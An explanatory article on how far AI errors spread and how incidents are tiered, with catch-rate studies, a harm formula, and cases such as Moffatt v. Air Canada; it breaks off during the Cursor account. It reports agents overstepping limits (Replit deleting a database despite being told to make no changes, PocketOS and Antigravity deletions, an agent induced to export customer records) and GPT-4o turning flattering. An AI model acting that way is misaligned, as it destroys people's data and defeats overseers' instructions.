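# Blast Radius and Severity Tiers for Internal and Customer-Facing AI Errors

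## What blast radius and severity mean for an AI error

An AI error is a wrong or unauthorised output or action by an AI system, whether or not the system appears to be working. The harm depends on the mistake itself, who receives the output, what the system is allowed to change, and how soon somebody stops it. Engineers who run large computer services use two terms to think about this, blast radius and severity. Both also apply to AI, though severity applies rather awkwardly.

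Suppose a shop refunds purchases within 30 days, but its AI assistant says the limit is 60 days when a customer asks about a coat she bought 45 days ago. If a support employee reads this answer before replying to her, he may know the rule or look it up, and then the mistake only wastes a minute of his time. If the customer reads the same answer on the shop's website, she posts the coat back and expects her money. Nobody who knows the policy checks the answer before she acts on it, and the shop cannot fix the error by telling one employee to ignore it. The assistant may also have given the same answer to everyone else who asked that week.

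The employee can still miss errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices before anyone uses them. If he notices 15 wrong answers out of 20, five customers still hear the wrong limit from him. The two settings also differ in reversibility, which is whether someone can undo the effect of an error and how much time and money that takes. Deleting a sentence from a draft costs nothing, but recovering a refund that the shop has already paid is slow and may cost more than the coat.

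### Internal-facing, customer-facing, and the cases between

An AI system is internal-facing when an organisation's staff use it and expect its outputs to stay within the organisation. It is customer-facing when its outputs or actions reach people outside the organisation without a staff member checking each one.

Many systems fall between internal and customer-facing. The support employee's assistant is nominally an internal tool whose drafts he checks before forwarding them. When he is busy and pastes the drafts without reading them, its errors reach customers unchecked, as they would from a customer-facing tool, only after a delay.

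An internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software, is a different kind of in-between case when that software is live. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy up the shop's policy database, and the agent wrongly changes the returns limit from 30 to 60. Customers never see the agent's messages to the manager, but every customer who opens the returns page sees the wrong limit. The labels "internal" and "customer-facing" describe the AI's audience, so they are a poor guide to how far an error can spread.

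### Blast radius

A blast radius is literally the distance from an explosion within which it does damage. Cloud engineers borrowed the phrase, and *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes how the idea came to matter at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. In 2006 AWS measured a system by the percentage of time it was available, such as 99.95%. That figure reflects how often and how long a system fails, but not how many customers lose service at once. In 2008 AWS introduced Availability Zones, named blocks of capacity with stated expectations about which failures would happen together.

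On 21 April 2011, a botched network change made 13% of the storage volumes in a single zone unavailable. Storage servers that had lost contact with their backup copies sent requests to a central control system and retried when those requests failed. The retries overloaded the control system, which the whole region shared, and this disrupted the storage service's programming interfaces across the region. Brooker and colleagues say this failure inspired the database they later built, which consists of a very large number of small independent cells, each serving only a few clients.

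Backup power illustrates the same idea. *Blast Radius* (2021), a blog post, quotes a press report on a talk in which Amazon's Peter DeSantis explained why AWS had stopped relying on backup batteries so large that they needed their own room. AWS instead put a small unit in each rack of servers, so a unit's failure puts only one rack at risk.

Begg and Kang (2025), in *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture*, give AWS's definition of blast radius as the "maximum impact that might be sustained" when a system fails or someone makes a faulty change. For AI errors, the useful definition is the most that one fault can affect (people, records, services, money) before someone stops it. Because this maximum depends on how people have built and connected the system, an engineer can estimate it before anything goes wrong. *What is Blast Radius?*, a glossary entry from the software vendor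 Antimetal, distinguishes blast radius, which exists before any failure, from severity, which people assess once an incident is under way.

AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* gives an example in which customers are spread over 10 cells. Each cell holds 10% of them, so a fault that stays inside its cell reaches at most 10% of customers. However, a system with *n* cells has *n* times as many failures, each with 1/*n* of the impact, so the total impact seems unchanged. AWS argues that cells are still better because engineers can test a small unit to its limits and repair it faster.

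For an AI assistant, an error may reach more than 10% of customers despite the cells. If all ten cells send their questions to the same model with the same written instructions, a mistake in those instructions reaches the customers of all ten. A canary deployment is more promising. The company gives a new version to a small fraction of users and watches what happens before releasing it to more.

The estimate should also include how long the error lasts. Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, separates spatial containment, which keeps a failure in one place, from temporal mitigation, which shortens it. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 400 refund questions a day and gets one in 20 wrong. If someone notices on the first evening, 20 customers have a wrong answer. After three weeks, 420 do, even though the fault itself is no worse.

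Any such estimate can be too low. Antimetal says the radius to worry about is the one nobody mapped, where two systems share a library or a quota and no diagram records it. This has happened in chaos engineering, the practice of breaking parts of a running system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* makes whoever runs an experiment responsible for minimising its blast radius. Yet O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a book chapter on the practice, gives a first-hand account of some experiments that were planned for a small percentage of users but cascaded to many more and required an emergency stop. Such a stop is a form of containment, which means preventing further harm before anyone knows the cause. With an AI system, containment might mean switching off a feature or withdrawing a permission.

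### Severity tiers

A severity tier is a label that ranks how bad an incident is and determines the response. Lower numbers mean worse incidents. In *Understanding incident severity levels*, Atlassian, which makes project and incident management software, describes the three tiers it uses for its own incidents.

| Tier | Atlassian's description | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV 1 | Critical, very high impact | Service down for all customers; breach of privacy or confidentiality; loss of customer data | Alert to on-call staff at any hour |
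| SEV 2 | Major, significant impact | Service unavailable to some customers; a core function badly impaired | Alert to on-call staff at any hour |
| SEV 3 | Minor, low impact | Slight inconvenience with a workaround; slower but usable performance | Staff handle it in working hours |

The last column is the reason for having tiers. Atlassian argues that without agreed levels, a team spends the first minutes of a serious incident working out how important it is and who should deal with it. The tier also governs escalation, which means passing an incident to people with more authority, or to outside parties, under set rules and deadlines.

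Severity differs from urgency, which Atlassian calls priority. A typo in the headline of a company's home page has low severity because everything still works, but the company may want it fixed within the hour. A crash that hits 0.05% of users is severe for them, but it may have to wait behind a broader problem. A wrong refund limit is like the typo in that every function still works, but customers rely on the limit when they spend money.

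The meaning of "severity" is less settled than the table suggests. Adaptive Capacity Labs collected definitions in use and found that severity could mean the effort and expense of resolving an incident, its negative effect on users, or its urgency. The refund error would score differently on each, since correcting it might take one edited line, but it could have misled hundreds of customers.

Severity numbers are also easy to misread, because SEV 1 is the worst tier on some scales but not on others. It is the worst at Atlassian and at PagerDuty, a company whose software alerts on-call staff. PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* reserves SEV-1 for critical issues that warrant telling the public and involving executives. Other scales start at zero. Gremlin's *How To Establish a High Severity Incident Management Program* classifies losing 90% of customer requests for ten minutes as a SEV 0. Meta's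 scale also has a tier above SEV1. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), which covers an incident where an employee acted on an internal agent's wrong advice, describes SEV1 as the company's second-highest rating.

The meaning of a less severe tier, such as SEV 3, also depends on the scale it comes from. On Atlassian's three-tier scale, SEV 3 is a minor incident, but on the longer scales that Atlassian presents alongside it, SEV 3 is an incident that could become major if nobody deals with it quickly.

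### A wrong output is not an outage

Apart from lost data and broken confidentiality, Atlassian's examples all describe a service that has stopped, slowed down or become a nuisance to use. Staff can see these problems because pages fail to load, error counts climb and customers complain. The shop's assistant gives its wrong answer promptly and in good English, so staff may not notice the error.

Ordinary measurements can miss false answers completely. One AWS measure of availability is the number of successful requests divided by the total number of requests. A request that gets a fluent, false answer still counts as successful, so the assistant could misstate the refund limit to every customer for a month and show 100% availability.

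Severity scales that cover internal incidents can still underrate AI errors. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, rates incidents by their effect on its product and on its own teams' ability to work. A SEV-4 blocks or delays one or two teams, and a SEV-5 blocks no users. An internal assistant that gives wrong answers blocks nobody, so someone applying the scale literally would put the error at the bottom, next to cosmetic bugs, whatever staff then did with the answers. Some severity scales written for AI try to address this problem.

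A fault of this kind occurred at scale on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. A monitor that checked only whether the model replied would have missed the fault, because the problem was in what the model wrote.

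AI faults can also be intermittent. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up a person's order history to tailor its advice. It is usually accurate, but sometimes it reaches a limit on lookups, can't read the order history, and gives generic advice instead. A tester who tries it when few people are using it might never see this. If an assistant gives a wrong answer one time in 50, and each attempt is independent, a tester who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing only good answers.

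Since no alarm goes off, someone has to look at the outputs directly. Monitoring intensity is how much of a system's activity people or software check, how closely they check it, and whether they do so before or after it takes effect. The sampling rate, which is one part of monitoring intensity, is the fraction of outputs they check.

Even after finding the fault, the shop may not know whom it affected. In an outage, the failed requests give a fair list, but here the affected conversations look like all the others. The shop needs to have kept the text and then has to search it for refund limits, which could be worded in many ways. If employees copied the answer into emails, the assistant's own records won't show who received it. Ezell and colleagues want developers and companies that deploy agents to retain activity logs so that investigators can establish causes. Those logs are also the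 obvious place to start tracing recipients.

This is awkward for a scale like Atlassian's, where the step from SEV 2 to SEV 1 can depend on whether a fault affects some customers or all of them. For an AI error, that count may be missing in the first hours, when people have to choose a tier. Until then, it is sensible to base the tier on the blast radius, the most customers the fault could have reached, and to lower it as the real number comes in.

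### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Company tiers rank events by severity, while public bodies also need to distinguish actual harm from potential harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, which are errors that could have caused harm but did not.

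So the 60-day answer is a hazard if the support employee catches it, and an incident if the customer pays to post back a coat that the shop will not take, because Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property.

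## How the audience and the system's access determine the damage

Before a wrong output causes a loss, somebody may review it, notice the fault, stop the output or repair the result. An internal setting usually makes most of these steps easier.

### From a wrong output to a loss

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two public databases. It uses "agent" broadly, to cover everything from chatbots to programs that delete files. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected other people or later actions. In 60, somebody could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it. Two other categories contain 42 incidents each. In one, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human failed, and in the other, the people affected had no effective way to undo or correct the result. An incident can fall into more than one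 category. The databases rely on reports from journalists and the public, so these figures do not show how common each failure is. An error that a colleague quietly corrects, for example, is unlikely to be included.

The audience has little effect on whether the system produces an error. An employee may word a question better than a customer would, but both get the wrong limit if the assistant works from an outdated policy document.

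An internal setting should help most with review, because the reader often knows the subject and sees the output before anyone relies on it. Yet specialist organisations can still miss basic errors. In one of the incidents, the consultancy Deloitte produced an A$440,000 report for an Australian government department, partly with an OpenAI model. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication.

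A draft does no harm until somebody uses it, so staff have some time to reconsider it. They lose that time when the output goes straight into a working product. An agent at Lovable, a service that builds apps from written requests, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

Employees are also better placed than customers to notice a fault that earlier checks missed. Two colleagues can compare conflicting answers and know whom to tell, while a customer who reads one wrong refund limit has nothing to compare it with. But staff lose much of this advantage when they can't see an agent working. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, points out that users must then either rely on the agent's report, which may be inaccurate,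 or read the record of its steps.

Stopping the fault should be easier inside an organisation too, since staff can switch off their own tool while a customer can only complain. Some customer-facing outputs reach people before anyone can step in. For example, Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications on Apple devices, announced that a darts player had won a championship before the final had taken place. However, staff with the authority to stop a tool may still not manage it. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot that managed technical incidents kept mistakenly sending out field technicians while staff tried to stop it. Each needless trip cost money that the company could not get back by stopping the bot later.

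Even when an AI system only produces text, its errors can be hard to repair once they have left the organisation. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Those results were removed but came back three days later.

### The arithmetic of expected harm

A simple formula combines these steps:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *h*

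Here *N* is the number of outputs before someone stops the fault, *p* is the error rate, *r* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *h* is the average harm from a wrong output that somebody uses. Reviewers therefore miss *Np*(1 − *r*) wrong outputs. *N* rises when people are slow to notice or stop the fault, and *h* rises when the effects are hard to repair.

In an invented example, the shop's assistant gives 2,000 answers a day and 2% of them, or 40, are wrong. Each wrong answer a customer receives costs the shop £20 on average.

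| Who reads the answer first | Catch rate | Wrong answers reaching customers each day | Cost each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0% | 40 | £800 |
| Staff who check drafts well | 75% | 10 | £200 |
| Staff who check drafts badly | 25% | 30 | £600 |

How well an internal step protects customers depends on how many errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 25%, the shop pays staff to read every draft and still sends out three quarters of the errors.

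How long a fault lasts can matter more than who the audience is. If the assistant answers customers directly and the shop fixes the fault after three days, customers receive 120 wrong answers. If the assistant instead writes drafts for staff who check them badly, and the fault lasts five days, customers receive 150.

Reviewers can shorten that time as well as catch individual errors. Staff with a 75% catch rate notice 30 wrong drafts on the first day, which is plenty of evidence of a fault. If one of them reports it, the shop can correct the assistant that afternoon. If they all just fix the drafts and carry on, the assistant will produce another 40 wrong answers the next day. Although *N* and *r* are separate in the formula, a good reviewer who reports problems lowers the harm through both.

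### How often people catch AI errors

Whether 75% or 25% is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and recent experiments mostly give discouraging answers.

The nearest match to the shop's arrangement comes from medicine, where doctors check AI drafts before sending them to patients. Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in 2025, which PCMed Project summarises in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before sending the replies.

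*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with the errors. If that range applies to each error separately, the doctors caught 25% to 35% of them. At that rate, 26 to 30 of the 40 wrong answers in the shop's example would reach customers. Medical Economics adds that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The sample was small and no real patient was waiting for an answer, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a working clinic.

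*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at why reviewers miss defects. In the study, 36 people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, wrong and failed the automatic checks in two, and wrong but passed the checks in two. In the last two, participants could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or devising their own tests. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

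Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results. They often did not realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

Laziness does not explain much of this, because participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. But it was often the wrong kind. In 23 tasks they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, participants had to produce a program that added up a member's charges, and the hidden defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect at once, because the balance should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not.

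In 35 tasks, targeted checking produced a result that could reveal the defect. Participants recognised what the result meant in only 30 of them, and failed to fix the defect in four of those. In the harm formula, an error that a reviewer notices but does not correct counts as uncaught.

The success rate also varied widely by task, with participants fixing the defect in 75% of attempts at the easiest and 8% at the hardest. Suppose 20 of the assistant's 40 wrong answers are as easy to catch as the defect in the easiest task, and 20 are as hard to catch as the one in the hardest. About five of the easy ones and 18 of the hard ones would get through. If the hard ones also do more damage, an average catch rate will make the reviewers look more useful than they are.

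These were short exercises with planted defects, and the tasks varied more in difficulty than the researchers had expected, so the 39% applies only to this set of defects. The mismatch between confidence and success probably generalizes better, partly because the doctors showed something similar.

### Do experts do better?

People usually trust internal settings because the readers are experts, and experts do catch more errors. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing the subject matters more than being used to the tool.

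The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed the same pattern. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

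Experts can have only a small advantage over the public in catching AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public recruited online judged tutoring decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestion made fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the wrong labels caused some of the errors. A reviewer who starts from an AI draft may therefore do worse than one who works without it.

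One response is to hide the AI's answer from reviewers until they have formed their own view. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for this but also shows a drawback. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, showing people its two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, there was no statistically reliable gain, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Another group, who worked on smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same lopsided reliance, but they scored 25.1 points lower than the people who saw its answers on the questions the model got right.

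Better displays may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising agents that operate computers, tested a new interface for judging whether the agent had done its work correctly. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Why the catch rate moves

The catch rate probably depends on the error rate, although the formula treats them as independent, because reviewers pay attention when they expect mistakes. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

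Their experiment provides some evidence of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that people use an AI less when they see it make more errors. In that experiment, 577 people made diagrams with an AI whose error rate was set at 10%, 30% or 50%. The researchers measured use rather than checking, but both findings fit the idea that people adjust their trust to the mistakes they see.

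This could cancel much of the benefit of a better model. If the shop cuts its assistant's error rate from 2% to 1%, but staff relax and catch only 50% of the errors instead of 75%, ten wrong answers a day still reach customers, the same number as before.

Attention can also recover. In the second half of the programming experiment, after participants had seen how their first three solutions fared, they fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. Practice may explain part of the gain. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, so the improvement seems to have come from checking the right things.

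Careful review takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Correcting AI drafts may use up the time they were supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of this problem that used 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. For the shop, reading 2,000 drafts a day at one minute each would take more than 33 hours of staff time, so many organisations will check only a sample.

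### Customers as the last reviewers

The zero in the table for answers sent directly is a simplification, because some customers know the policy or look it up, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle false answers from AI systems and finds that direct evidence from real customers is rare.

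They separate three steps: doubting the answer, checking it against another source, and deciding whether to rely on it. For example, a customer may suspect that 60 days is too generous but still post the coat, because checking is a nuisance and the answer came from the shop's own website. Most of the studies measured only the final decision, so they can't show which step failed.

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that an assistant can make mistakes, a company's cheapest protection, had the weakest and most mixed effects. Links to sources did better, since they make checking easier, and so did specific information about where a system tends to fail. An explanation from the AI could make people more likely to rely on a wrong answer. So the shop would do more for its customers by linking to the returns policy under each answer than by adding a disclaimer to the page, though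 customers would still have to click on the link.

### When the system can act

The formula works best for a stream of similar answers, each of which does roughly the same damage when it is wrong. It works less well for an agent that can change things, because a single wrong action may do more damage than all the agent's other mistakes combined.

In another invented example, an agent makes one wrong change a day. Almost all cost £10 to fix, but one in 500 deletes an important database and costs £1 million. The average cost of a wrong change is therefore about £2,010. A team that reviews three months of records will probably find no deletion and conclude that the average is £10.

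According to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it used an access token, or digital key, that someone had issued for managing internet domains but that could also delete live data. It did this damage even though its audience was entirely internal and it produced very few wrong outputs.

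For an agent, then, it makes more sense to start with the worst action available to it. CIO Dive quotes Chris Betz, AWS's chief information security officer, making a similar distinction between drafting and acting. He sees more room for error when AI helps an employee with a first draft, and says his tolerance is much lower for agents that act with some autonomy. The distinction applies equally to staff tools and customer tools.

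An agent cannot delete a database if its credentials do not allow deletion, but companies often rely on instructions instead. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it to make no changes. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against other requests, whereas a missing permission prevents the action.

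Permissions are also easy to misjudge. PocketOS's token had broad powers despite its narrow purpose. Agents may also inherit the access of the person who starts them. Wang and colleagues say this happened before an AWS outage in December 2025. An agent can still misuse legitimate access. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. The firm required no approval for the export, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left.

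An approval step would have helped there, but only if the approver paid attention. The experiments on catch rates apply to actions as much as to drafts. If an employee clicks "approve" 80 times a day and 79 of the requests are harmless, the dangerous one may look like the rest.

A mistaken deletion can take a few minutes to fix or destroy a whole business, depending on whether a copy survives. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that an undo function cannot be added after an action has destroyed what is needed to reverse it. Companies therefore need to decide in advance which actions an agent may take. For example, a company could let the agent archive files but not erase them, and keep backups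 that the agent's credentials cannot access.

Reversing an action does not always reverse its effects. If an agent changes a shop's returns limit, an engineer can change it back in a minute, but the shop has still lost the money it refunded in the meantime. In another incident, an agent trying out a booking system removed a person who had never used the agent from a waiting list, and then could not restore their place.

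The damage from a wrong change to the returns limit depends on where the limit is used. If the database feeds only a staff handbook, a few employees see the wrong number. If it also feeds the website, the tills and the automatic refund system, the error reaches customers through all three, none of which looks like AI. The engineer therefore needs to trace which systems and people use whatever the agent can change.

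Removing all write access closes most of these routes, but a read-only agent can still give bad advice. If an employee with wide access follows that advice, the employee's permissions determine the damage, as in the incident at Meta that The Verge reported.

### How companies restrict agents in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how companies handle these choices in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed development teams for 20 case studies and surveyed practitioners online. From 306 survey responses they kept 86 that described systems in production or pilot use.

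Of the 67 systems with data on users, 52% mainly served an organisation's own employees and 40% served outside customers. Most of the rest served other software. Teams told interviewers that they deployed internally first because errors there had less serious consequences and human oversight was easier to arrange.

That is a reasonable policy, but the interviews record what the teams believed, and the researchers did not measure and compare the harm from internal and external errors. The policy also assumes that the reviewers are good and that the agent can't do much damage by itself. Many teams had restricted their agents to limit that damage. One team's agent had read-only access to the live system, which it used to investigate technical faults and write bug reports for engineers. Others made agents work in a sandbox, an isolated copy where automatic checks ran before any change reached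 the real system. Another team matched the agent's access to that of its user. This stops junior employees from using the agent to exceed their authority, but it gives an agent working for a senior engineer a great deal of power.

Developers put tighter limits on customer-facing systems by restricting them to particular collections of documents, fixing the order of their actions and requiring human approval at critical steps. Even these systems usually supported experts who checked the final output, so the 40% figure does not mean 40% of agents sent unchecked answers to the public. Some fell between internal and customer-facing use, as with the support employee's drafts.

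Most agents also worked in short stretches. Of the 60 systems with data on this point, 68% took fewer than ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Short stretches give people more chances to notice a mistake, but they offer little protection if one of the permitted steps is an irreversible deletion.

Human checking was the most common way to judge whether outputs were correct, used in 74% of the 31 systems with a response to this question. The study does not report how many errors those people caught. Some errors also took a long time to show up. Insurance agents, for example, might get no clear signal until the company lost money or a patient's approval came late.

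The sample is not representative of all companies. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and they took part only if their employers allowed it. The survey probably overrepresents people in the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, especially since the field was changing while they collected the data. Their evidence is stronger on why teams chose particular restrictions. Teams that had trouble making agents reliable were able to deploy them by limiting what the agents could access.

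## Errors that reach customers directly

Correcting the assistant is not enough to put things right once a customer has received a wrong answer. The customer may have spent money because of the answer, and the organisation may be legally responsible for the loss. Other customers may have received the same answer, and any of them can post a screenshot of it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day. While doing so, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within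 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November. An employee could also have prevented the loss. When Moffatt phoned the airline on the first day, the employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late applications. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund.

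The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Moffatt said they would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, and the tribunal believed them, partly because they had looked into the discount beforehand and pursued the refund afterwards.

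Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but it could not explain why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It relied on the terms of its tariff too, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

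Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. The two fares in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36, apparently through human error, so Moffatt probably received C$10 too little.

That is a trivial sum for an airline, but the same reasoning would apply to anyone else who relied on the chatbot. If 1,000 passengers had each lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have been about C$650,000.

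However, the decision is a weak precedent. The law firm Lerners LLP points out that the tribunal only hears claims of up to $5,000. Air Canada also provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case hardly tested how a company could show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Later rulings

A higher court in Germany has since reached a similar conclusion. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot described the company's two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed any specialist training. The chatbot also gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. Each of these answers ended with an offer to book an appointment.

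The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Aesthetify a formal complaint. The company immediately switched the chatbot off, then changed its instructions and added a filter to block the German word for a medical specialist. It admitted that the answers were false, but would not pay the association's costs of €260 or sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. On 12 May 2026, in a judgment the association has published, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay the €260, and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each future breach.

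Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its training material contained no false claims about the doctors, and that the public knows AI answers can be wrong. The court rejected all three arguments and even treated the successful repair as evidence that the company had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it. Quick containment protects later customers, but Aesthetify was still liable for what the chatbot had already said.

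The association did not need to find a patient who had lost money, because German unfair competition law covers misleading statements that could influence consumers' decisions. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) stresses that accurate training data is no defence under the ruling. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes signs that courts are in effect moving towards strict liability, under which a company can be liable even if it was careful. That conclusion may be premature, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June.

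On 28 May 2026, a court in Munich held Google responsible for false statements about two publishers in its AI-written search summaries. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, a defence similar to Air Canada's second argument. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* notes that the ruling was a preliminary injunction about specific statements, so it does not make Google liable for every AI error.

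A Chinese case had the opposite outcome. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and the answer included a campus that did not exist. When he challenged it, the reply included a promise to compensate him if the information was wrong and a suggestion that he sue. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The news site Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim, partly because an AI is not a legal person. Rivers had also refused to treat a chatbot as a separate entity, but he concluded from this that its words were the airline's.

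The difference may come from each system's purpose. Air Canada's chatbot explained the airline's own policy, whereas Liang asked a general AI system about a campus its provider did not run. The law firm Gowling WLG says Chinese courts now consider whether the provider was at fault, and are strict about illegal content but pragmatic about accuracy. A shop would be unwise to rely heavily on that pragmatism if its assistant misstates the shop's own returns limit.

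DLA Piper found no comparable US decision as of June 2026. However, under California's AB 316, a 2025 law, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that US courts could also apply the old doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a business to the promises of someone who reasonably appears to speak for it.

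### Publicity and the Cursor support bot

Companies sometimes pay because of publicity rather than a ruling. In 2026 Zack Giacomelli agreed to sell his used BMW back to a Toronto dealership after negotiating online with "Quinn", which turned out to be a chatbot. The Drive, citing CBC News, gives the price as C$27,162.79. Giacomelli owed that amount, and the dealership said the chatbot had misread it as an offer after a human employee's miscommunication. The dealership withdrew the offer but reinstated it after CBC News made contact. Carscoops puts the pricing mistake at $7,000, several times the Moffatt award.

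Publicity can also spread the error itself, as happened in April 2025 with Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere. Some users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between computers. One contacted support and received an email from "Sam", an AI support bot. The email said that limiting each subscription to one device was "a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek, but Cursor had no such rule.

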